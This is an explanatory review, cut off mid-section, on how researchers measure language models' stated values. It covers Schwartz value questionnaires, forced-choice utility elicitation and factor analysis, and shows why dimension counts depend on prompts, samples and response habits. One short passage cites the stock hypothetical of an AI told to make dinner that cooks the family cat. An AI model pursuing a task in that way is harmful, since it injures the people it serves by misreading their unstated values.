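# How many dimensions do language models' values have? Factor structure and coherence of their stated preferences

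## What is measured, and why anyone counts dimensions

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. When people ask these models questions that facts can't settle, such as whether to report a friend or how to weigh an animal's pain against a farmer's income, the answers lean in recognisable directions. Over the past few years, psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure these leanings, mostly with instruments from research on people. They then examine whether the answers vary in hundreds of unrelated ways or whether a few underlying tendencies account for most of the variation. They also examine whether one model's choices are consistent enough to form a single ranking of outcomes from worst to best.

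Developers make a language model in two main stages, and both shape its answers. In pre-training, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and it learns to predict the next piece of text. The resulting *base model* will continue a sermon as readily as a flame war. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) and by rewarding the outputs they like and penalising the ones they don't (reinforcement learning), often based on human judgements. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the network learns to simulate many different characters during pre-training, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a value questionnaire given to a chatbot measures that character, whereas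 a base model has no single character to measure.

### Rating an item on a scale

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a standard psychological test, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 one-line descriptions of imaginary people, such as someone who thinks it is important to look after the people close to them. The respondent rates how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6. In the older 40-item version used in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 1 means "not at all like me", 3 means "a little like me" and 6 means "very much like me".

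Rozen and colleagues sent all 57 items at once and told the model to give its ratings without explaining them. They averaged the ratings of the three items for each value, then subtracted the model's average over the whole questionnaire, which left only the relative priorities. Value researchers do the same with people, because some respondents rate everything high.

The items are based on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* distinguishes ten values by the goal each one expresses and arranges them in a circle: power (status and control over others), achievement (success by society's standards), hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (novelty and challenge), self-direction (thinking and acting for oneself), universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of the people one deals with), tradition (respect for inherited customs), conformity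 (holding back whatever would upset others or break the rules) and security (safety and stability), which is next to power. Neighbouring values are compatible. For example, someone who pursues personal success usually gains social standing too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as when pursuing success leaves no time for a friend who needs help. Two axes summarise the circle: self-enhancement (power, achievement) against self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence), and openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) against conservation (security, conformity, tradition). Hedonism falls between openness and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. Rozen and colleagues used a later version that divides the same circle into 19 values.

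People's value ratings predict their behaviour to some extent. Schwartz describes a laboratory game in which students divided money between themselves and an unseen partner. Of those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice, compared with 35 to 43% in the other groups.

The link is less reliable for language models. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) found in *ValueBench* that a model's rating of a statement can contradict the advice it gives a user on the same matter, and that assistants often decline to rate themselves on the grounds that an AI has no such traits. They therefore rewrote each item as a request for advice and had a second model score how far the reply leaned towards yes. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) also reports frequent gaps between questionnaire results and open-ended conversation. The careful term is therefore *expressed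 values*, meaning what a model favours in its answers and choices, with no claim about underlying motives.

### Choosing between two outcomes

A rating scale lets a model call everything important. To prevent this, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a *forced choice* in *Utility Engineering*. They showed a model two short descriptions of the world, labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with only a letter. Their list of 500 outcomes includes "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", so a model might have to choose between those two. From many such choices they estimated a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

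A model can't abstain from a forced choice, so its answer can depend on the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, either $3,000 or a car, it picked option A in both orders. But at $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both orders. They concluded that the model expresses indifference by always picking A when the format gives it no other way to do so. They therefore normally ask every question in both orders, with ten samples per prompt, and record the share of answers that favour each outcome. If the model always picks A, each outcome gets half the answers.

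Across many models, utilities fitted after the averaging predict unseen choices better. This is decent evidence that a fifty-fifty result reflects indifference, but it doesn't rule out that the model can't tell which outcome is better. A model that picks the letter A whenever it can't tell would also come out at fifty-fifty, even though it hasn't judged the outcomes equally good.

### Why one answer is not the measurement

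A model may give different replies to the same question. The network computes a probability for each possible next *token* (a word or a piece of one), and software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. If the network gives "A" a probability of 70%, ten repeats will give roughly seven As. The 70% is the quantity to measure, since any single reply is only one random draw.

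Responses also vary with the prompt. Rozen and colleagues found that their models' values correlated with one another much as people's do when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value. With the plain instructions, the results were nothing like those from a human population. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the view that value expression is "fundamentally a distribution, not a fixed point". The researchers sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, over 625 scenarios, and represented each model as a cloud of responses in the space of Schwartz's ten values.

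Post-training narrows the spread of a model's answers, at least for a fixed prompt. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three open base models with their post-trained versions by having each model play respondents answering 59 economic questions from a survey of Americans. The base models came closer to the real spread of opinion in every comparison. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gave GPT-4o each pairing of persona and survey question fifty times. For 57% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer every time. The paper also tested OLMo-2, whose training stages are all public, by asking it at each stage to draw answers in stated proportions. On a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete miss, its error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning,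 0.41 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

A narrow cloud might mean that the Assistant character has firm opinions or, more simply, that post-training reduces the variety of all outputs, regardless of character. Grief-Albert and colleagues consider the second explanation and something close to the first. The second deserves weight because the same narrowing appears in questions that don't involve convictions. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls.

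Agreement between models raises the same problem. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), 105 models from more than twenty laboratories answered simple open questions. When asked to name a tree, they said "oak" 95% of the time. If a hundred models also agree that benevolence matters more than power, some of that agreement may have the same source as their agreement on "oak", but nobody has measured how much. These experiments also rely on GPT-4o and fairly small open models. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that developers don't release the base versions of their strongest systems, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on those systems.

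### Why the number matters

Much early writing on AI safety held that human values are vast and often unspoken, which would make them hard to build into a machine. Mazeika and colleagues recall the stock example of an AI that is told to make dinner, finds no food in the fridge and cooks the family cat. The difficulty depends partly on how many independent components good values have. Suppose there are a great many, such as honesty, care for strangers, restraint with power and not harming pets, and success with one doesn't help with the next. Training must then get every one of them right, and a developer who manages nearly all of them still ends up with a model that is wrong somewhere, perhaps fatally. If the components instead move together, so that training a model to be more honest also makes it kinder and less grasping, far fewer things have to go right, and good values become much easier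 to instill. But training that made one component worse would then make the others worse too.

### Three meanings of "how many dimensions"

Anyone using a number of dimensions in that argument needs to know which of three things it counts. *Between-model dimensions* are the independent ways in which the values of a set of models differ. *Within-model dimensions* are the independent features of outcomes on which one model's preferences depend, such as how many people live, who gets the money, and whether somebody had to lie. *Separately trainable dimensions* are the values that training can change without changing the others.

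Suppose ten models weigh the same fifty considerations identically. The set has no between-model dimensions, because a researcher who gives the models a questionnaire will find no differences in their answers to analyze. Each model still has fifty within-model dimensions, because a change in any of the fifty considerations can change its choice. If one model then gave twice as much weight to animals, the set would gain one between-model dimension, while the within-model count would stay at fifty. Neither count determines how many dimensions are separately trainable. That number is fifty if training can raise each weight without changing the others, and one if raising any weight always raises the rest in fixed proportion.

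This confusion is easy to make because the best-known results in this area count the dimensions along which respondents differ. Schwartz's two axes, for example, summarise how priorities vary from person to person, and they don't imply that any one person cares about only two things. Factor analysis, the usual statistical tool for finding such axes, also works on differences between respondents, so when the respondents are different language models, it counts the dimensions along which the models differ.

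That count could be low simply because the models are too similar to differ in many ways, even if many considerations go into each one's choices. Ren and colleagues found that all six of their models scored high on security, benevolence, self-direction and universalism and much lower on power. Zhang and colleagues found that the more advanced of their 106 models cluster tightly, in a region outside the range of the human respondents.

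The argument about hitting a target depends on dimensions that can be trained separately, and questionnaires alone can't identify these. Zhang and colleagues report that changing the prompt or adding step-by-step reasoning shifts some values, while others shift only when researchers retrain the model's weights. This suggests that some values may be separable, but even when two values respond to different treatments, changing one can still change the other. Testing for this requires training a model on one value and then measuring all the others.

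## How factor analysis counts dimensions

The psychologist Charles Spearman laid the foundations of factor analysis in 1904 while studying human abilities, and researchers now apply it to language models with little change. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the full procedure for 80 models in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They analyze features of the models' behavior as they work through tasks with software tools, but the arithmetic is the same for value ratings.

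### From a table of answers to eigenvalues

The analysis starts with a table that has one row per respondent and one column per item. The analyst standardises each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so every item has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The table then no longer shows how highly the models rate an item overall, only which models rate it above or below the average. Next, the analyst computes the correlation between every pair of items to form the correlation matrix, R.

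Suppose a large number of models rate four items, two about honesty and two about animals. Items in the same pair correlate at 0.8, and items from different pairs at 0.2:

| | Honesty 1 | Honesty 2 | Animals 1 | Animals 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Honesty 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Animals 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Animals 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |

A *principal component* is a weighted sum of the items. The first component uses the weights that make this sum vary most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Each later component has the largest variance possible among sums that don't correlate with the earlier ones. The variance of each component is an *eigenvalue* of R, written λ.

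In the example, the first component weights all four items equally, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2. The second adds the honesty items and subtracts the animal items, and its eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4. The last two are the differences within each pair, each with an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix sum to the number of items, here 4, because each standardised item has a variance of 1. The first two components therefore account for 3.6 of the 4 units of variance, or 90%.

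So the four items have roughly two dimensions. The *participation ratio*, (Σλ)²/Σλ², estimates the number of dimensions without a cut-off. It equals k when k eigenvalues are the same and the rest are zero. Here it is 16/(2.2² + 1.4² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 16/6.88, or about 2.3.

A large first component doesn't by itself mean there is only one dimension. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires and reduced each questionnaire to one score. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in these scores, the next two for 12.0% and 6.8%, and the first five together for 74.0%. Those shares imply a participation ratio of about 4. They describe the 45 summary scores rather than the 1,354 items behind them, so they leave out any further dimensions within a questionnaire.

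### Components and factors

Principal component analysis divides up all the variance in the items, including variance that affects only one of them, such as the effect of an ambiguous word. The common factor model separates this item-specific variance from what the items share. It assumes that a few unobserved factors produce the correlations:

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

Λ (lambda) is the table of loadings, with a row for each item and a column for each factor. The correlation that the model implies between two items is the sum, across factors, of the products of their loadings, and ΛΛᵀ computes this for all pairs at once. Ψ (psi) has entries only on the diagonal, so it adds to each item's own variance without changing the correlations between items. The sum of an item's squared loadings is its *communality*, the share of its variance that comes from the common factors, and the remaining share is its *uniqueness*.

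If the two-factor solution treats the four items alike, each has a communality of 0.8 and a uniqueness of 0.2. The two factors then account for 80% of the variance, compared with 90% for two components. The extra ten points are item-specific variance that the components included. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models' scores on 44 tests of ability. They used the factor model because a single peculiar test can dominate a component.

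The choice between principal component analysis and factor analysis can change the count. Suppose the questionnaire also has one item about respect for the dead, which correlates with none of the other four. Principal component analysis gains a component with an eigenvalue of 1, and the participation ratio rises from 2.3 to 3.2. The factor model still has two factors, and all of the new item's variance goes into Ψ. A value that only one question measures can't appear as a common factor, however much the language models differ on it.

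### How many factors to keep

An old rule named after Henry Kaiser keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it carries more variance than a single item. The rule gives the right answer in the worked example but tends to keep too many components, because unrelated items in a finite sample correlate a little by chance, which pushes some eigenvalues above 1.

*Parallel analysis* measures how large eigenvalues get by chance. Zhao and colleagues generated 500 tables of random numbers with as many rows and columns as their real table. They computed the eigenvalues of each random table and took the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, of the second largest, and so on. They then went down the list of real eigenvalues, keeping factors until an eigenvalue no longer exceeded the matching percentile. Because they were fitting the factor model, they did this after subtracting an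 estimate of Ψ from the correlation matrix.

Parallel analysis doesn't always settle how many factors to keep. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 25 models rated 240 statements about their own behaviour. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, but Contreras judged many of them to be small by-products of the method. He compared solutions with five to nine factors for fit, replicability and ease of interpretation, and kept five, which departed from the rule he had registered in advance. He also kept only the 100 items that loaded clearly on one factor. The five factors may be the useful ones, but their number depends partly on his judgement.

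Two studies of language models' abilities arrived at very different numbers of factors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied parallel analysis to 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks and kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Maimon and colleagues combined the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and kept eight. Maimon and colleagues also used more varied tests, so the rule isn't the only reason for the difference, and they don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

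### Rotation and naming

The factor model doesn't have a unique solution. In the worked example, the unrotated loadings describe a general factor and a contrast between honesty and animals. Turning both axes by 45 degrees gives one factor for honesty and one for animals:

| Items | Factor 1, unrotated | Factor 2, unrotated | Factor 1, rotated | Factor 2, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honesty items | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
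| Both animal items | 0.71 | −0.55 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Both versions imply the same correlations, so the data can't distinguish them. Analysts usually rotate until each item loads heavily on one factor and barely on the others, because the result is easier to read. Rotation doesn't change the number of factors, but it does change what each one seems to be about. Zhao and colleagues used *varimax*, which keeps the factors uncorrelated, while Contreras used *oblimin*, which lets them correlate. In the example, letting the factors correlate can remove the small loadings: each pair loads 0.89 on its own factor and 0 on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.25.

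The analyst names each factor last, based on the items with the highest loadings. Maimon and colleagues had two language models propose the names. A name can easily imply more than the loadings support. For example, Zhao and colleagues call one of their factors "responsible", although its characteristic features are words such as "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". A factor may also reflect something the researcher did not mean to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size.

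To check whether a factor recurs in new data, researchers compare its loadings in the two analyses. *Tucker's congruence coefficient* for two lists of loadings, a and b, is Σab/√(Σa²Σb²), which equals 1 when the lists are proportional. By convention, two factors count as the same if their coefficient is 0.95 or more. The threshold needs to be high because clearly different factors can still have a large coefficient. For example, the rotated honesty factor above, with loadings of 0.89, 0.89, 0.11 and 0.11, has a congruence of 0.79 with a factor that loads equally on all four items.

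Contreras's five factors reached at least 0.957 when he compared the first 15 runs of every model with the next 15. Both halves contain the same 25 models, so the comparison rules out random variation between runs as the source of the factors, but it can't show that 25 other models would produce them.

### Items that every model answers alike

Suppose the questionnaire on honesty and animals has a fifth item, "It is wrong to poison a town's water supply", and every model gives it the top rating. Its variance is zero, so it can't be standardised and its correlations with the other items are undefined. The analyst therefore drops it. The eigenvalues are still 2.2, 1.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and the participation ratio is still 2.3. Adding a hundred more items that every model rates the same wouldn't change the count either.

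Plisiecki and colleagues removed 32 such items from their main analysis. Thirty came from one questionnaire about coping with stress. Only two models had given a usable answer to every item on that questionnaire, so an item counted as unanimous if those two agreed.

Researchers also screen out agreement between models before they run a factor analysis. Contreras avoided words such as "always" and "never" in his statements because they draw uniform answers. Zhao and colleagues discarded 39 of the 118 features that were stable within tasks and consistent across them, because differences between models made up less than a tenth of the variation. This screening makes sense when the aim is to tell models apart, but it reduces the chance that traits shared by the models will appear in the results.

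### What counts as a respondent

The rows of the table can also be repeated runs of one model. The rows then differ because tokens are chosen at random, and a factor is a group of answers that vary together from run to run. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) reports separate factor analyses of five models' answers to a questionnaire on self-regulated learning. Parallel analysis gave four factors for Gemini, five each for Claude and Mistral, six for GPT and seven for LLaMa. These numbers describe variation within each model's output, not how many ways the five models differ from one another.

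If the respondents are personas played by one model, the factors describe how the model portrays differences between people. Rozen and colleagues obtained human-like correlations this way, by telling models what sort of person to be. If the respondents are different prompts, a factor groups the answers that shift together when the wording changes.

Factor analysis of fine-tuned variants, which are copies of one model trained further on different examples, comes closest to showing which values training can change separately. The result still depends on the examples. If they differ only in how cautious they are, the analysis may find a single factor, even though other examples might have changed those values separately.

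Treating repeated runs as separate models makes a sample look far larger than it is, a mistake that *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls pseudoreplication. Contreras ran each of his 25 models 30 times, but his sample is still 25 models, not 750. He avoided the mistake by weighting each of a model's 15 runs in each half of the data by 1/15, so that every model counted once. When he replaced the runs with one average row per model, he recovered the same five factors, with congruence of at least 0.990.

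Even using one row per model requires deciding what counts as a separate model. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, count the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as two respondents because they are distinct trained systems. But they consider it an open question what makes a model an individual.

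### What a small sample of models can't show

Data from 25 models, with one row per model, can yield at most 24 components, just as two points always lie on a line and three always lie on a plane. The limit is the same whether the models answer 30 items or 3,000. Once the analyst has subtracted the mean from each column, the 25 deviations in that column add up to zero, so the last row can be calculated from the other 24.

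This ceiling distorts every measure of dimension. If 240 items were unrelated, their true participation ratio would be 240, but the ratio measured on 25 models would be about 22. The eigenvalues would still add up to 240, so the 24 that aren't zero would average 10, and the Kaiser rule would normally keep all of them.

The correlations are also unreliable at this sample size. With 25 respondents, two unrelated items have about a 5% chance of a correlation stronger than 0.4, positive or negative. Since 240 items form 28,680 pairs, more than 1,400 pairs would exceed 0.4 by chance. A real correlation of 0.2, like the one between honesty and animals in the example, would be hard to distinguish from chance. Haznitrama and colleagues hold that a valid factor analysis requires more than 100 respondents, which few studies of language models have.

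The 25 models are also not independent observations, because models from the same developer share training data and methods. A quirk of one company's post-training can appear in several rows of the data and make otherwise unrelated items correlate. Contreras, whose sample includes four models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, acknowledges that his effective sample is smaller than 25. He repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. In every run, at least 90% of the items he had kept stayed on their original factor, but the congruence of one factor fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's models. For studies with very few models, the *validity-guided workflow* recommends treating the results as descriptions of those models only.

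### How the items shape the factors

The questionnaire would still influence the results with a larger sample. Adding three honesty items to the worked example, with the same correlations as the first two, raises the first component's share of the variance from 55% to 62% and shifts its weights towards honesty, even though the models haven't changed.

Items can also produce a factor that has nothing to do with their content. Some respondents tend to pick high numbers whatever the statement is, and others pick low ones. Meyer and colleagues describe an answer x with the equation

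x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's true level of the trait, b is the habit of answering high or low, and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for a statement such as "I worry about things" and −1 for a reversed one such as "I keep my cool". A nervous respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, whereas a respondent with a high b agrees with both.

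To test whether the trait or the habit has the larger effect, the researchers average each respondent's raw answers to the ordinary statements and to the reversed ones separately, then correlate the two averages across respondents. The correlation is negative if the trait has the larger effect and positive if the habit does. If the correlation is ρ, the habit's share of the variance that the two produce is (1 + ρ)/2. On a 300-item personality test, ρ was between −0.69 and −0.82 for 20,993 people, and between +0.61 and +0.81 for 56 models. The habit therefore accounted for 9 to 16% of this variance among people and 81 to 90% among models.

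When all the statements in a questionnaire point the same way, an analyst can't tell from the answers whether a model has the trait or just a habit of answering alike whatever the statement says. Across 29 questionnaires and tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average where the items ran almost entirely in one direction, and close to zero where half of them were reversed. In a 20-item questionnaire, an average correlation of 0.61 gives the first component at least 63% of the variance, which an analyst could easily mistake for a strong trait.

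The habit was weaker but still present in the ten proprietary models. The tests covered personality and attitudes to risk, so the size of the effect on value questionnaires is still unknown. Subtracting each model's average rating, as Rozen and colleagues did, removes the habit if it is uniform, but also removes any real difference in how much the models value things overall. It also reduces the number of dimensions by one, because each model's scores must then add up to zero.

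## Human value questionnaires given to models

In surveys using Schwartz's questionnaires, most populations rank the values in a similar order, with benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. People who rate one value high also tend to rate its neighbours on the circle high and the opposite values low. These correlations, rather than the ranking, are what researchers need to count dimensions. A model could match the human ranking without matching the correlations, since the ranking depends only on average ratings.

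### A circle that depends on the prompt

Rozen and colleagues looked for both regularities and compared the models' answers with those of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Each of the six models filled in the 57-item questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts, at a temperature of 0 and again at 0.7. The Basic prompt asked only how much each imaginary person "is like you". The other four told the model whom to answer as. In the Value Anchor prompt, this was a person who holds one particular value, described with phrases such as "obeying all rules and laws". The researchers took these phrases from another questionnaire based on the same theory, so the prompt named a value without repeating the items that measure it.

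They compared the correlations by *multidimensional scaling*, which places the 19 values as points on a plane so that values with strongly correlated ratings lie close together. On the map made from people's answers, the values form a circle in the order that Schwartz's theory predicts. The orientation of such a map is arbitrary, so the researchers shifted and rotated each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible. The misfit is the sum of the squared distances remaining between matching points, so 0 is a perfect match.

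| Prompt | Whom the model answers as | Misfit across models and temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nobody in particular | 0.42–0.92 |
| Names | Someone with a given title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | Someone of a given age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Persona | A character the model has just invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value Anchor | A person with one stated value | 0.10–0.23 |

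Value Anchor gave the best fit, or tied for it, in every case except Google's Gemma 2 27B at the higher temperature, which fit slightly better with ages and hobbies (0.15 against 0.17).

The ranking was much easier to reproduce. For many combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation with the human order was above 0.8, although GPT-4 with the Basic prompt was far below that. The models also exaggerated the human pattern. With Value Anchor at temperature 0, they rated power over others 1.7 to 2.3 points below their own average, compared with 1.4 points for people.

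The absence of Schwartz's circle under the Basic prompt is weak evidence against structured values. Repeated runs of one prompt differ by little more than the random choice of tokens, so there is hardly any variation to correlate. For Gemma 2 27B at temperature 0, some values didn't vary at all, and the correlations were undefined. One person who took the test 300 times in an afternoon wouldn't produce the circle either. Rozen and colleagues conclude that a model isn't an individual with a coherent set of priorities. Their observation that models sometimes gave inconsistent ratings to items about the same value under the Basic prompt is better support for this conclusion.

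Value Anchor succeeded because models anchored on one value also rated the neighbouring values high. The researchers checked this and found that ratings fell with distance from the anchored value around the circle, roughly along a sine curve. Only Gemma 2 9B departed noticeably from this pattern.

Such a curve is enough to produce the circle. Let θᵢ be the position of value i, and suppose a model anchored on value j rates value i at cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). If the anchors cover the circle evenly, the ratings of values i and k correlate across anchors at cos(θᵢ − θₖ). The correlation is 1 for values in the same place, 0 for values a quarter-circle apart and −1 for opposites. For 19 evenly spaced values, the correlation matrix has two eigenvalues of 9.5, and the rest are zero.

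The two dimensions therefore appear because the experimenters chose anchors all around the circle and the models reproduced the way values tend to go together in people. Their success is impressive, because the prompt mentioned only one value and the model filled in the rest to match. But a good actor who played each of these characters would produce the same circle, whatever the actor's own values were.

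### The same circle in the wording of the items

Rozen and colleagues leave open where models learn which values belong together. Much of this structure may come from the meanings of the words. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, tested this without asking a model to rate anything. They used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The best of their five embedding models, Linq-Embed-Mistral, turns each of the 57 items into 4,096 numbers, which the researchers treated as if they were ratings from 4,096 respondents.

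Raw embeddings don't work well here. All the items share a style and a sentence pattern, so even items about opposite values have similar embeddings, and the negative correlations that Schwartz's theory predicts don't appear. Pellert and colleagues solved this with a method they call SQuID, which subtracts the average embedding of all 57 items from each one. Value researchers centre people's ratings in the same way, and here each of the 4,096 numbers in an embedding is treated as a respondent. The subtraction makes some correlations negative automatically, because the centred embeddings must add up to zero, but it doesn't determine which pairs of values will have them.

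Across the 171 pairs of the 19 values in the preprint, the similarity of the embeddings correlated at 0.74 with the correlation in people's answers, so the wording explains 55% of the variance in the human correlations. Items for the same value were also about as consistent with each other in the embeddings as in people's answers. The average *Cronbach's alpha*, which measures how closely a set of items rises and falls together, was 0.77 for the embeddings and 0.70 for the human data.

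The resulting map is roughly circular, with the three kinds of universalism side by side and power opposite them. After rotation, its congruence with the human map was 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other, below the usual threshold of 0.95. One difference is that stimulation is closer to hedonism in the embeddings than in people's answers.

The questionnaire is freely available online, so the embedding model may have read it, along with accounts of Schwartz's theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much. Even if it does, much of the human value structure can be recovered from the output of a model that doesn't choose or recommend anything. A chatbot that rates items by what their words mean could therefore produce a human-like circle without having preferences organised that way.

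Chatbots could still have such preferences. Words for ambition and status probably occur together partly because the same people pursue both. A model with human-like motives would also produce the circle, so the circle is consistent with either explanation.

### Whether the test measures the same thing

Psychologists face a version of this problem whenever they take a test to a new population. They ask whether it has *measurement invariance*, meaning that it measures the same thing in both groups. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, define it with the equation

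F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

where x is the set of answers, w is the respondent's true level of the trait, v is the group and F is the distribution of answers. Once the trait level is fixed, knowing the group should tell the researcher nothing more about the answers. In the simplest model, x = λw + ε, where λ contains the loadings and ε is noise, so the loadings must be the same in both groups. Suppose that "I feel comfortable around people" has a high loading on extraversion for humans, but models agree with it mainly because it sounds pleasant. A model with a high score then isn't more extraverted than one with a low score, and comparing either with a person is meaningless.

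Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 questionnaires about the *Big Five* personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They first measured the tendency to agree with every item. After reversing the scores on items such as "I am introverted", they subtracted the average for the reversed items from the average for the ordinary ones. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and a program that always answers "agree" on the five-point scale scores 4. The average over roughly a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and the other two models scored up to 1.5.

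The researchers then had each model fill in a 60-item questionnaire 100 times while playing different characters, with descriptions such as "I love to hike". When people answer this questionnaire, a five-component analysis gives each trait its own component, and reversed items load on it with the opposite sign. No model reproduced this pattern under any of the prompts. Without characters or some other imposed variation, the answers varied too little for a factor analysis. They conclude that either the models don't have personality in the human sense, or the test measures something else in them.

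These models are old, and the choice of characters limits what the result shows. Knowing that a character likes hiking is little help in predicting most of the Big Five traits, whereas Rozen and colleagues directly varied the values that their questionnaire measures. A model may reproduce the human structure when the prompts state the relevant differences but fail when it has to infer them.

Later work removes some of these doubts. The 56 models in Meyer and colleagues' study answered without role-play, and a general tendency to answer high or low still affected their answers more than the traits did, whereas in humans the traits matter more. The evidence against invariance is therefore strong for personality tests, but it is less direct for value questionnaires because Schwartz's circle does appear under some prompts.

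Many studies of models' values nevertheless take invariance for granted. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 106 models. They labelled each item of the World Values Survey in advance with the Schwartz values that it supports or opposes, then combined the models' answers using those labels. This puts people and models on one map, but it assumes the human structure without testing whether models share it. Other researchers have looked for factors in models' own vocabulary, as in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025).

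### Items from real conversations

A questionnaire that fails to show invariance could still be useful if it predicted what models do. To test this, researchers need items that resemble ordinary use and have a known connection to values. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) built such a set from 104 queries found in chatbot logs, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each query.

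An average of 46 people rated each of the 520 replies by how similar it was to their own thoughts. The raters also filled in a short Schwartz questionnaire about their values. A reply counted as an item for security, for example, if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' security scores, so nobody had to judge which value it expressed.

This precaution mattered, because when the researchers put samples from two existing datasets through the same procedure, only 5% of the items in one and 10% in the other matched their original value labels. Only 11% of the replies that GPT-4o wrote to express a particular value correlated with that value.

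The tags are still noisy. With 46 raters, a correlation of 0.3 or more arises by chance about 2% of the time. There are 5,200 pairings of a reply with a value, so about 110 would pass the threshold even if replies and values were unrelated. In the actual data, 286 passed with a positive correlation.

Han and colleagues asked 44 models how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, using three prompts with the options in both orders. After the same centring that Rozen and colleagues used, benevolence, security and self-direction scored highest in most models, and power, achievement and tradition scored lowest. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* describes a similar profile in earlier studies, except that the favoured values also included universalism and conformity.

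Within a model family, each larger model's scores varied more across the ten values, while each smaller model's scores were almost the same for all ten. The larger models may have clearer priorities. Or their ratings may only depend more on what the items say, since a small model that gives similar ratings to whatever it reads would also score almost the same on every value.

The researchers also tried to shift GPT-4o's values with prompts. Steering it towards universalism, power, hedonism or self-direction raised that value more than any other, but steering it towards benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 points and security by 1.08. The curve that Rozen and colleagues found on the questionnaire doesn't seem to hold fully for realistic items, at least for this model.

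### What models say about themselves and what they are likely to write

*Value Portrait* still asks models to rate themselves. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used the same replies but measured how likely a model is to write them. They summed the model's log-probabilities for a reply's tokens to get log P(r | s), the log-probability of reply r in scenario s. To score a value, they averaged this number over the replies tagged with that value in each scenario, then over scenarios. The study covers eight open models, from 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, because developers of closed systems seldom reveal these probabilities.

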